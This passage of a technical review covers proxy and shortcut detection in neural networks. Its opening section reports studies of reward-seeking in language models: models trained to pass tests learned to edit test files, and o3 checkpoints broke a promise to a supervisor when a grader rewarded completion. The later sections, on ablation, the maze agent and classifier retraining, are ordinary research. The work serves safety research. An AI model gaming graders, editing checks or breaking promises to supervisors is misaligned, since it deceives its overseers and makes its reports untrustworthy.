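To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. For instance, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

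Results for the user-pleasing version were less clear. On three other sets of coding tasks, it slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing training had been the least effective.

The evidence that this training was weaker is mixed. When asked directly, the user-pleasing version named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions named theirs 99% and 94% of the time. But on 54 held-out tasks where the authorities disagreed, the user-pleasing version followed users 72% of the time, and the other two followed their authorities 67% and 70% of the time. The method may therefore overstate the grader's influence, or the model may favour different authorities on different tasks. The user-pleasing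 version's gaps moved towards users on all four sets of tasks compared with the original model, so a change in the gap seems more trustworthy than its sign.

For another check, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained with rewards for passing tests and that had learned to edit the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

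These figures cover only comprehensions, but the gaps were generally larger in the reward hackers across the other styles and tasks too. The documents don't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so wouldn't explain the increase. The increase suggests that the training also made the models more responsive to graders in general.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

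Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or European law. The estimated probability of an increase was above 99.9% in each comparison. Results varied more between individual sets. On the ten sets with an ethical conflict, 20 of 30 comparisons had more than a 95% probability of an increase. On another set, which combined coding with moral dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

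The gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat and near zero. Højmark and colleagues take this as evidence that the change was specific to the grader. The flat gaps count against a growing preference for the leadership over users, for example, but later checkpoints might still make more use of all the documents. If training doubled the weight on every authority, a gap of 1 would become 2, while a gap of 0 would stay at 0.

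The late checkpoint did mention the documents' claims more often. On the ten sets with an ethical conflict, the share of the longest-reasoning responses that mentioned them rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. When the researchers kept only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of the ten sets. On the original four sets, the models mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. So thinking about the grader more often may be part of how reward-seeking grows, rather than a rival explanation for the trend.

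### Breaking a promise

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested whether a model's honesty depends on the grader. Their documents described agents that could either complete a task by secretly breaking a rule or admit failure. In the test, the model needed an editing tool to finish a coding task, but it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool before it could get the necessary access. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

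| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Reward-seeking therefore seems to affect more than coding style, but both honesty tests compared the grader only with the leadership.

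The early checkpoint's 16-point gap indicates that it relies partly on the grader. The model might switch between strategies and follow the grader completely in about one episode in six, or it might combine them and give the grader a little weight in every episode. The average can't distinguish these two cases. Sorting episodes by whether the model's reasoning mentions the grader would help somewhat, but a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. On several tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, while their final actions seemed aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

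Reliance on the grader also varies with the task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because a model might think about graders when a task resembles its training but use other strategies in ordinary conversation. They tested mostly short coding tasks, so the gaps don't show how strongly the grader would influence the same model in a long research project or a conversation about someone's health.

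### Side effects of the documents

The documents can change behaviour regardless of which preferences they assign to each authority. Both versions of the honesty documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both.

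Fine-tuning can also damage the model. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that 2% to 10% of gpt-oss-120b's responses ended in random or document-like text, and that some fine-tuned models scored lower on general benchmarks. Fine-tuning also weakened the motives it was supposed to measure. Models trained to please one authority followed it in 67% to 72% of held-out conflicts before this fine-tuning, but in only 37% to 46% afterwards.

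Random variation between training runs seems to be a smaller problem. Five copies of a smaller model, trained on overlapping samples of the documents, differed by at most 6 points.

### Whether the beliefs take hold

A gap in the grader's favour could also arise because the model learned the grader's preference better than the other authority's. After training on both sets of documents, the reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b correctly recalled the grader's preferences 98% of the time and the leadership's 67%. The leadership-pleasing model recalled European law's preference only 27% of the time in one comparison, but always recalled it after training on the same legal documents alone.

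Højmark and colleagues attribute such differences to the models' motives. In some answers about European law, the leadership-pleasing model recalled both preferences and still gave the leadership's. In others it confused the two, so its motives may not explain every error.

Some claims may also be more plausible than others. A code grader might well check quotation marks, but a company's leadership probably wouldn't care about them. Comparing the grader with Python's official style guide would help test this, but Højmark and colleagues haven't done so.

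A model may be able to recall a belief without acting on it. Højmark and Scheurer found that models often answered direct questions correctly but didn't use the information on later tasks. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the model gives no weight to the grader, that it gives both authorities equal weight, or that it didn't recall the documents during the task.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning. They next trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. Learning to cheat can make a model misbehave more widely, and the documents should have prevented this by making cheating seem acceptable. Instead, these models scored higher on a misalignment scale (0.37 to 0.55) than models trained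 to cheat without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

Documents that connected reward hacking with a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, did influence the model after the same training. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations more easily than override existing ones. Their test concerns the effects of later training, so it bears only indirectly on the contrastive method. But the result is less worrying for the style experiments, where the beliefs are mostly new, than for the honesty experiment, which requires one copy to believe that OpenAI's leadership would sacrifice honesty to complete a task.

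If the late checkpoint didn't believe this, it would have thought that the grader and the leadership both wanted honesty in the condition where it broke its promise 9% of the time. With the weights above, the log-odds gap would then be 2w_G instead of 2(w_G − w_D). That would still show that the checkpoint relied on the grader, but not that the grader outweighed the developer. The 87% doesn't settle this, because it is close to the checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents.

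### Released models, future models and reasons for seeking reward

The o3 results come from one training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b is a released model, and its 33-point gap suggests that a released model can still rely on the grader, at least on short coding tasks.

More capable models might notice that their new beliefs are false. Højmark and colleagues used language models to search about 80,000 responses for signs of this, and reviewed the suspicious ones themselves. They found one response, from a reward-hacking model, that treated a grader's preference as a possible red herring. The search could only detect doubts that a model expressed, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will keep working as models improve.

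The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could easily satisfy an AI that only wanted a high score from its grader, without changing the deployed model. But a high score alone wouldn't satisfy a model that sought approval to protect some other goal.

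A tester could try to separate these motives with documents about a grader whose scores nobody uses for training or deployment decisions. A model motivated by the score itself should still follow this grader, but one motivated only by avoiding modification would have no reason to.

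## Confirming by intervention that each proxy is used

The tests so far change what a model receives, such as a picture's background or its training documents, and record what it does. They can show that a cue matters, but not where in the network it takes effect. A probe can find units that encode the cue, but the output may not depend on them. To check whether it does, a tester can edit those units directly and see whether the output changes as it would if the cue itself had changed.

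### Three ways to edit activations

The simplest edit is ablation, which usually means setting a component's activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If a unit normally ranges from 20 to 55, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they have never received, and the resulting errors may be unrelated to the cue. An average is less extreme, but it may still be a value that no single input produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice of ablation changed the results.

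We can make a more specific prediction by patching in activations from another input. Suppose a group of units carries the background cue. If we copy their activations from a picture with a husky's usual background into a picture of a wolf in snow, the "wolf" score should fall about as much as it would if we changed the background itself. If we instead copy them from another picture with the same snowy background, the score should barely change. If both patches have the same effect, the units probably carry something else.

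The tester can also add a direction. Averaging the activations over pictures with snow, and subtracting the average over similar pictures without it, gives a vector v. The tester then replaces the activations h on a new picture with:

h′ = h + α · v

A positive α should raise the "wolf" score on pictures without snow, and a negative α should lower it on pictures with snow. If α is large, the edited state may be unlike any the model reaches by itself, so the edit can produce behaviour that the model would never show in deployment. Adding a random vector of the same size is a useful control.

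All three edits are worth running on conflict inputs as well as ordinary ones, because ablating attention in the bracket classifiers had a much larger effect on conflict strings than on familiar ones.

### Ablating two proxies separately and together

Ablating one component at a time can miss both of two redundant proxies, as it did in the model with weights (2, 2). Suppose a tester suspects that group A carries the ear cue and group B carries the background. The table gives invented results for two models on ordinary pictures, where the cues agree. One model adds its cues, and the other uses whichever cue is stronger. The score is for the right answer, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

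| Ablated | Adds the cues: score | Adds the cues: accuracy | Uses the stronger cue: score | Uses the stronger cue: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 98% | 4 | 98% |
| A | 2 | 97% | 3.9 | 97% |
| B | 2 | 96% | 3.8 | 96% |
| Both | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Ablating A costs one percentage point and ablating B costs two, but ablating both costs 48 and leaves the model guessing. The difference is the interaction:

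interaction = loss from ablating both − loss from ablating A − loss from ablating B

The interaction in accuracy is 48 − 1 − 2 = 45 points for both models. The interaction in scores is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 for the model that adds its cues and 4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 3.7 for the model that uses the stronger one. We can therefore tell from accuracy that a model has a spare cue, but we need the scores to tell how it combines its cues.

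The interaction can also be negative. If ablating A, B or both lowers the score from 4 to 0, the interaction is −4. This would happen if A and B were successive steps in one mechanism, in which case the tester has found one proxy in two places.

Ablating two groups also damages a network more than ablating one, whatever the groups do. The tester should therefore ablate pairs of unrelated groups of the same size for comparison. A more direct check is to ablate A and then change the background in the picture. If the model has fallen back on the background, its answer should change with the background.

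### Backup components

B might contribute all the time, or only after A is ablated. Measuring B's own effect on the output before and after ablating A would distinguish these cases.

Some components of GPT-2 Small become more important in this way. When the model completes the sentence about Mary and John, three attention heads called name movers do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. If researchers ablate them, backup name movers take over some of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different rankings find the eight known backups among the model's other 141 heads. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model places a random backup above a random non-backup only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grows after the three main heads are ablated raises this to 94%.

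Other models also compensate for removed components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts that McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers in Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda traced such self-repair partly to LayerNorm, which rescales the model's running total. Removing a component can shrink the total, and the rescaling then magnifies whatever is left.

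Some of this apparent repair may not involve a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that in the name task, the heads it could test were already counteracting the main heads in the intact model. Suppose a main head adds 5 to the right answer's logit and a second head responds by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 3. Ablating the main head also removes the second head's response, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. The smaller drop can look like a backup taking over, even though the second head has only stopped subtracting 2.

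A counterweight is not evidence of another proxy, and even a real backup may not use a different proxy from the component it replaces. GPT-2's backup name movers copy the same name as the heads they replace, so the tester still has to test inputs on which the cues disagree after the ablation.

### A maze agent that seeks cheese and a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to find several proxies inside an agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 agents to move a mouse through a maze, each on 100,000 generated mazes. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ended the episode. In training, agent n's cheese was always somewhere in the n × n squares at the top right. The paper studied agent 5, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters.

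When the cheese could be anywhere, this agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes towards the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither. To find out what determined the choice, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside the training area and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

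They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of reaching the cheese from three distances:

log-odds = b0 + b1 · (cheese to corner, straight line) + b2 · (decision square to cheese, in steps) + b3 · (decision square to cheese, straight line)

The fitted values of b1, b2 and b3 were −1.41, −0.58 and −0.52, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, 11 percentage points better than always predicting "cheese". Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than a point.

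The team's original post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, shows the effect with two mazes. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in the other it doesn't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

Straight-line distance to the cheese would not affect an agent that only minimized the number of steps to its reward. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close. This is the least certain of the three effects. They repeated the regression on 13 of the 15 agents, and the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero or positive in four of them.

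The regression shows that the agent's choice depends on the maze, but it doesn't show how the agent makes that choice. The agent could switch between two strategies, or it could add a pull towards the cheese to a pull towards the corner and follow the stronger one.

### Editing the cheese channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, watched the activations, and found 11 channels that tracked its position. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and mostly negative ones elsewhere.

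According to the team's post, setting all of channel 55 to zero reliably made the agent slightly less inclined to seek cheese and changed nothing else. Ten other channels also tracked the cheese, so we would expect a small effect from redundancy, and ablation alone doesn't show that channel 55 hardly mattered.

Patching gave a clearer result. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the agent mainly by carrying the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

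A second comparison gave weaker evidence. On average across every square in 30 mazes, patching the cheese channels changed the agent's action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random location and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. As the researchers had predicted, only the cheese channels were sensitive to the location, but the gap was smaller than they had expected. Averaging over every square dilutes the effect at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

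The researchers could steer the mouse by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to each chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

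Steering worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the corner. An agent that adds together a pull towards the cheese and a pull towards the corner would behave this way, because the edit moves only the pull towards the cheese.

### Removing one pull and strengthening the other

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations on a maze with and without the cheese, with the mouse at its starting square. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every later step made the agent much less likely to choose the route to the cheese, and it usually headed for the corner instead. Random numbers of similar size made its movements somewhat incoherent, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the effect.

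Adding the cheese vector had no effect, possibly because the vector mainly controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place, and the network already detects it well enough. Other results fit this explanation. Subtracting the vector often produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the maze. A vector from one maze worked in others, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

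For the corner, the researchers compared each maze with a copy in which the agent could reach a higher point at the top right. Adding the difference, the corner vector, made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects at once.

The interventions therefore support the cheese proxy more strongly than the corner proxy. Removing information about the cheese reduces cheese-seeking, which is good evidence that the agent normally uses that information. The only successful edit for the corner strengthened corner-seeking, sending the agent further into the corner than it usually goes. This shows that the network can respond to such a signal, but not that the signal drives its ordinary behaviour. The better evidence for the corner proxy is that the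 agent goes to the corner when there is no cheese.

### Where the pulls meet

A follow-up analysis of the same agent traced part of the conflict to channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, which is associated with moving up. In mazes like those in training, a high value almost always means that the route to the cheese goes up, and the mouse follows it. When the cheese is elsewhere, a high value still goes with moving up in 95% of mazes, but this usually doesn't lead to the cheese. Editing the channel in 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%.

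A similar channel is associated with moving right. By this stage, the network seems to represent moves more than destinations, so a channel associated with moving up can serve either proxy. Ablating that channel can improve the agent's behaviour without showing which proxy the ablation weakened. A tester who wants to remove only one proxy would do better to look for an earlier layer, where the cheese still has its own channels.

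Trim and Grayston (2024) independently examined the same kind of agent in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In a maze with no cheese, it moved up with a probability of over 80%. To check whether it moved up regardless of where the corner was, they built a maze in which going left brought it closer to the corner, and it went left with a probability of 96%. With cheese at the bottom left, it tended to move right.

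They also tested whether the mouse went to the corner in order to reach the cheese. When they placed the mouse in the corner, it had less than a 10% chance of moving towards the cheese, which counts against this idea. In another maze, an attribution map gave high values to the area around the cheese while the mouse moved in the opposite direction. A tester who looked only at the map might have concluded that the mouse was heading for the cheese.

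Each of these results comes from a single maze, so they illustrate the pull towards the corner but don't measure it. In the early layers they viewed, Trim and Grayston found no channel that responded only to the cheese. This is consistent with the 11 channels, since cheese-tracking could emerge later in the network. The finding could also depend on the agent, because agents 1 and 2 never learned to pursue cheese outside the top-right area.

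### One misplaced goal or several?

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, which can be described simply as having learned the wrong goal. One argument in the discussion under the team's post is that this description can't be right for the mouse. For agent 1, the cheese was always in the corner square, so going to the corner earned full reward, and the agent learned to do that. For agent 5, the cheese could be on any open square in a 5 × 5 area. A mouse that went to the corner and ignored the cheese would often have missed it, so corner-seeking alone doesn't fit the training data.

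By this argument, the agent must have learned something about cheese, but a single rule could cover both behaviours, such as "head for the top right, and take any cheese that is close enough". The parts can change separately, which favours describing them as several proxies. Subtracting the cheese vector mostly removes the cheese-seeking and leaves a mouse that can still navigate to the corner.

However, two proxies may be too few. The researchers first treated mazes in which the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner as exceptions, but later decided this was a mistake. They now describe the agent's goals as richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner".

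Another disagreement concerns what the edits changed. A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just record where the agent believes the cheese is. One reply was that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Another was that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple parts like these.

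The commenter's reading fits the edits better. Moving a positive value in channel 55 changes where the mouse goes, and subtracting the cheese vector often acts like hiding the cheese. Neither edit clearly changes how much the mouse values visible cheese. To adjust the balance between cheese and corner, an engineer would need to find what determines how much the mouse values each. But to confirm that the mouse uses both cues, it is enough to know that its choice depends on the cheese's location and that it has another destination when that information is missing.

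### Refitting the last layer of a classifier

Image classifiers allow a simpler intervention. Most end in a linear layer, which multiplies each feature from the rest of the network by a weight and adds up the results. If a classifier relies on the background, the earlier layers may have failed to detect the animal's shape, or they may have detected it but the last layer gave it too little weight.

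Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish these possibilities with deep feature reweighting. They train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on a smaller set of images in which every combination of label and cue is equally common.

Suppose the features for shape and background are each +1 for "wolf" and −1 for "husky", and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 3. A wolf on a husky's usual background scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier labels it a husky. In the balanced set, the background matches the label only half the time, so refitting the last layer on that set shifts the weight to shape. With weights of 4 and 0, the same picture scores 4. If refitting greatly improves accuracy on pictures like this, the network had already encoded the shape.

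As with a probe, successfully refitting the last layer doesn't show that the original classifier used shape, because refitting would work equally well if the original weights had been 0 for shape and 4 for background. To tell whether the original classifier gave shape less weight than background or ignored it entirely, the tester also has to examine the original last layer, for example by removing the shape feature and measuring the change in score.

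A failed refit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network can discard important attributes before its last layer. They refit a classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significant improvements on several benchmarks. A tester whose refit fails at the last layer should therefore try earlier layers before concluding that the network never learned the feature.

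The balanced set may also be too small. Delzer and Bender had only eight images from each combination of class and cue, 32 in total, to refit the last layers of the classifiers they had used to test SpRAy. For Follicles, which is less imbalanced, they could use 372. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations.

| Set | Version | Before | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% |
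| Squares | asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling | symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling | asymmetric | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Blond | symmetric | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Blond | asymmetric | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17 | symmetric | 55.3% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17 | asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | original | 72.5% | 82.7% |

With 32 images, the average gain was 3.4 percentage points, and one classifier got slightly worse. The gain on Follicles was 10.2 points.

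Delzer and Bender acknowledge that their setup probably understates how well the method works. To give every repair method the same data, they reused training images to refit the last layer, while Kirichenko and colleagues recommend images that the network hasn't seen. Most of these classifiers already got every training image right, including the rare combinations, so refitting on those images left few mistakes to correct.

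Another of their results shows that a network can encode a feature even when refitting fails to reveal it. On symmetric Squares, refitting with 32 images raised accuracy by only one point. They also tried a method that generates extra images by changing the cue and keeping the right label, then fine-tunes only the last layer on the enlarged set. This raised accuracy to 94.5%, so the frozen layers must have encoded the small square's brightness, and the 32 images alone were too few for the refit to use it.

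### Cues that spread through the network

A classifier can become more accurate after retraining and still respond to the old cue. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report both effects on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 75.8% to 89.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 66.2% on UrbanCars. They also measured how far the predictions were from those for the same pictures without the cue, as a fraction of the original classifier's distance. After retraining, this fraction was still 0.61 on Waterbirds and 0.68 on UrbanCars.

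Their main experiment explains why a late repair might leave so much of the cue's influence. They ran a network on a picture and on a copy without the cue, such as the same bird without its background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the copy, and measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score for the copy)

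If the original picture scores 6 and the copy scores 2, a replacement that lowers the score to 2.4 gives W = 0.9. One that lowers it only to 5.6 gives W = 0.1.

Replacing the activations in early layers undid most of the cue's effect. In later layers, W fell and stayed low in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and network. This drop occurred at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information from the cue had spread to other positions, so replacing the activations at its original position was no longer enough to undo its effect.

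The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, is broader than this result. Removing the cue from the picture before the network processes it removes the cue's whole effect, by the definition of W. The network keeps using the cue only when the intervention removes it partway through processing, from one place, after the information has spread to other places. Convolutions mix neighbouring positions at every layer, so the network would probably also keep using information about the bird after the same kind of removal.

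The result still shows how ablation can mislead. A tester who replaced the background's activations only in a late layer would see almost no change and might conclude that the classifier ignores the background. Testing several layers or checking the result against a picture with the background edited out would avoid this mistake.

Wang and Lu also trained a module to reconstruct what the activations would have been without the cue, and to choose for each picture a layer that comes before the cue's effect is hard to undo. This reduced the remaining distance to 0.14 on Waterbirds and 0.17 on UrbanCars, and raised worst-group accuracy to 93.8% and 77.3%. With one fixed layer for every picture, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% and 73.9%. The module needs a mask showing where the cue is, so it can correct only a cue that the tester has already found.

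## Predicting which proxy will dominate after deployment

A confirmed proxy may rarely matter in deployment, or it may decide a large share of the outputs. This depends on how often the proxies conflict on deployment inputs, which proxy determines the output in each kind of conflict, and whether later training changes how much the model relies on each proxy.

### From test results to an error rate

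Suppose tests show that the wolf classifier follows the background in 60% of the pictures where the background and the animal conflict, and that it makes no other mistakes. If 2% of the pictures in deployment contain such a conflict, it gets 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2% of all pictures wrong. At a ski resort where 30% of the pictures contain one, its error rate is 18%. Because the model is the same in both places, testing it alone would not have predicted the increase.

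With several kinds of conflict, the errors add up:

error rate from conflicts = Σ_k c_k · w_k

Here c_k is the share of deployment inputs that are conflicts of kind k, and w_k is the share of those conflicts in which the model follows the unwanted proxy.

Both figures come from samples. If the background won 120 of 200 tested conflicts, its true win rate is probably between 53% and 67%. If 20 of 1,000 sampled deployment pictures were conflicts, the conflict rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together gives a cautious range of 0.6% to 2.1% for the error rate. A tester who finds no conflicts in 300 pictures can be 95% confident only that conflicts make up less than 1% of inputs.

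To count conflicts, the tester has to know which answer each cue indicates in each picture. The tester can train a separate detector for each cue and count disagreements, but when conflicts are rare, small detector errors can cause most of the disagreements. If two detectors are independently wrong on 2% of pictures each, and the true conflict rate is 2%, they will disagree on about 5.8% of pictures. A person should therefore check a sample of the disagreements.

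### When deployment conflicts differ from the tested ones

The 60% is an average over the conflicts the tester happened to build. Suppose 80% of them had light snow, where the model followed the background half the time, and 20% had heavy snow, where it always did. At the ski resort, 90% of the conflicts have heavy snow, so the model follows the background in 95% of them, and its error rate is 28.5% instead of 18%.

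A tester can record what varies between conflicts and fit a model that uses it to predict which proxy wins, as Mini and colleagues did with distances in the maze. The tester can then apply the fitted model to a sample of deployment inputs. This works only within the range of the tests. If every tested husky was clearly visible, the fitted model can't predict how the classifier will treat pictures in which snow hides the ears, where a dormant proxy might determine the output.

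People can also create conflicts on purpose. Someone who gains from a wrong answer will look for the kind of conflict that the unwanted proxy always wins, and will send only inputs that create it. For such users, the relevant figure is the highest w_k, however rare that kind of conflict is in ordinary use.

### What makes training favour a cue

Designers can't measure win rates directly if the model doesn't exist yet or they are still choosing between training sets, but they can estimate which cues training will favour. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The study controlled both in synthetic data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proposes versions of these two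 measures for realistic datasets.

For labels of +1 and −1, a cue's predictivity is the correct label times the label the cue gives, averaged over the training data. A cue that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

Availability uses the neural tangent kernel, a table K whose entry for two inputs measures how much a small training step on one changes the output on the other. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of labels across the training set, and the network learns a pattern faster if its eigenvalue λ is larger. In the simplest case, the share of a pattern still unlearned after time t is e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. At ηt = 1, a pattern with λ = 2 has 14% left to learn, and one with λ = 0.5 has 61%. If g is the list of labels that a cue gives, its availability is:

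A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

Availability is high when g consists mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues put a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits and found that the patch's availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

They also prove that a common cue can keep its advantage after training has finished. Their proof covers a linear network trained with squared error on data that form groups. If the groups' centres are at right angles, the influence of the direction towards a group's centre is:

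influence = π · m / (v + π · m²)

Here π is the group's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average spread within groups. In an example with m = 1, two groups that follow the shortcut each have 45% of the data, and two that go against it each have 5%. With v = 1, the influences are 0.31 for the larger groups and 0.05 for the smaller ones, because the best fit to spread-out groups is a compromise that favours the larger ones. With v = 0.001, the influences are 0.998 and 0.980, because the network can fit each tight group exactly and their sizes hardly matter.

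The experiments on real photographs are weaker evidence for forecasting. Lim and colleagues showed that the "shortcut labels" had higher availability than the true ones, but they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the predictions of trained networks. A forecaster would have to choose them before training. The differences were also small. On Waterbirds with the usual loss function, the shortcut's advantage in availability averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a spread of 0.045, so a single measurement could easily give the wrong order.

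Availability also depends on the network's starting point. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When training started from random weights, the colour-based labels had higher availability and the network relied on colour. When it started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true labels had higher availability and the network relied more on the animal. Measurements from one starting point may therefore not apply to another.

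### How predictivity and strength combine

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied both properties in one experiment. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten object classes, and blended in a texture tied to one of the classes. They then trained classifiers on fixed image features, mostly from pretrained networks, and tested them on photographs in which the texture indicated the wrong class. The table shows how often the classifiers chose the texture's class in these tests.

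| Strength of the texture | Matched the label 10% of the time | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3% | 19% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 25% | 79% |
| 0.35 | 5% | 29% | 86% |
| 0.50 | 6% | 34% | 90% |

With ten classes, a 10% match is no better than chance, so the first column shows that a visible texture does little harm if it doesn't predict the label. The largest jump is between 75% and 100%, so even a modest share of training conflicts can considerably reduce the unwanted proxy's win rate. These figures come from planted textures and would differ for natural cues.

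Degrading the pictures has a different effect from making the texture less predictive. With one vision transformer, a classifier trained on clear pictures with a 50% texture match reached 89.4% accuracy on inputs like its training data, and one trained on degraded pictures with a 100% texture match reached 89.1%. When picture and texture conflicted, the first was right 72.5% of the time and the second 3.7%.

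### Why learning speed can mislead

Networks learn highly available cues quickly, but when there are several shortcuts, the first cue learned does not always dominate later. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from random weights on a version of Waterbirds in which they had shrunk the birds by 40%. The background matched the label in 95% of the training pictures. About 78% of the pictures showed landbirds, and the network at first predicted "landbird" every time.

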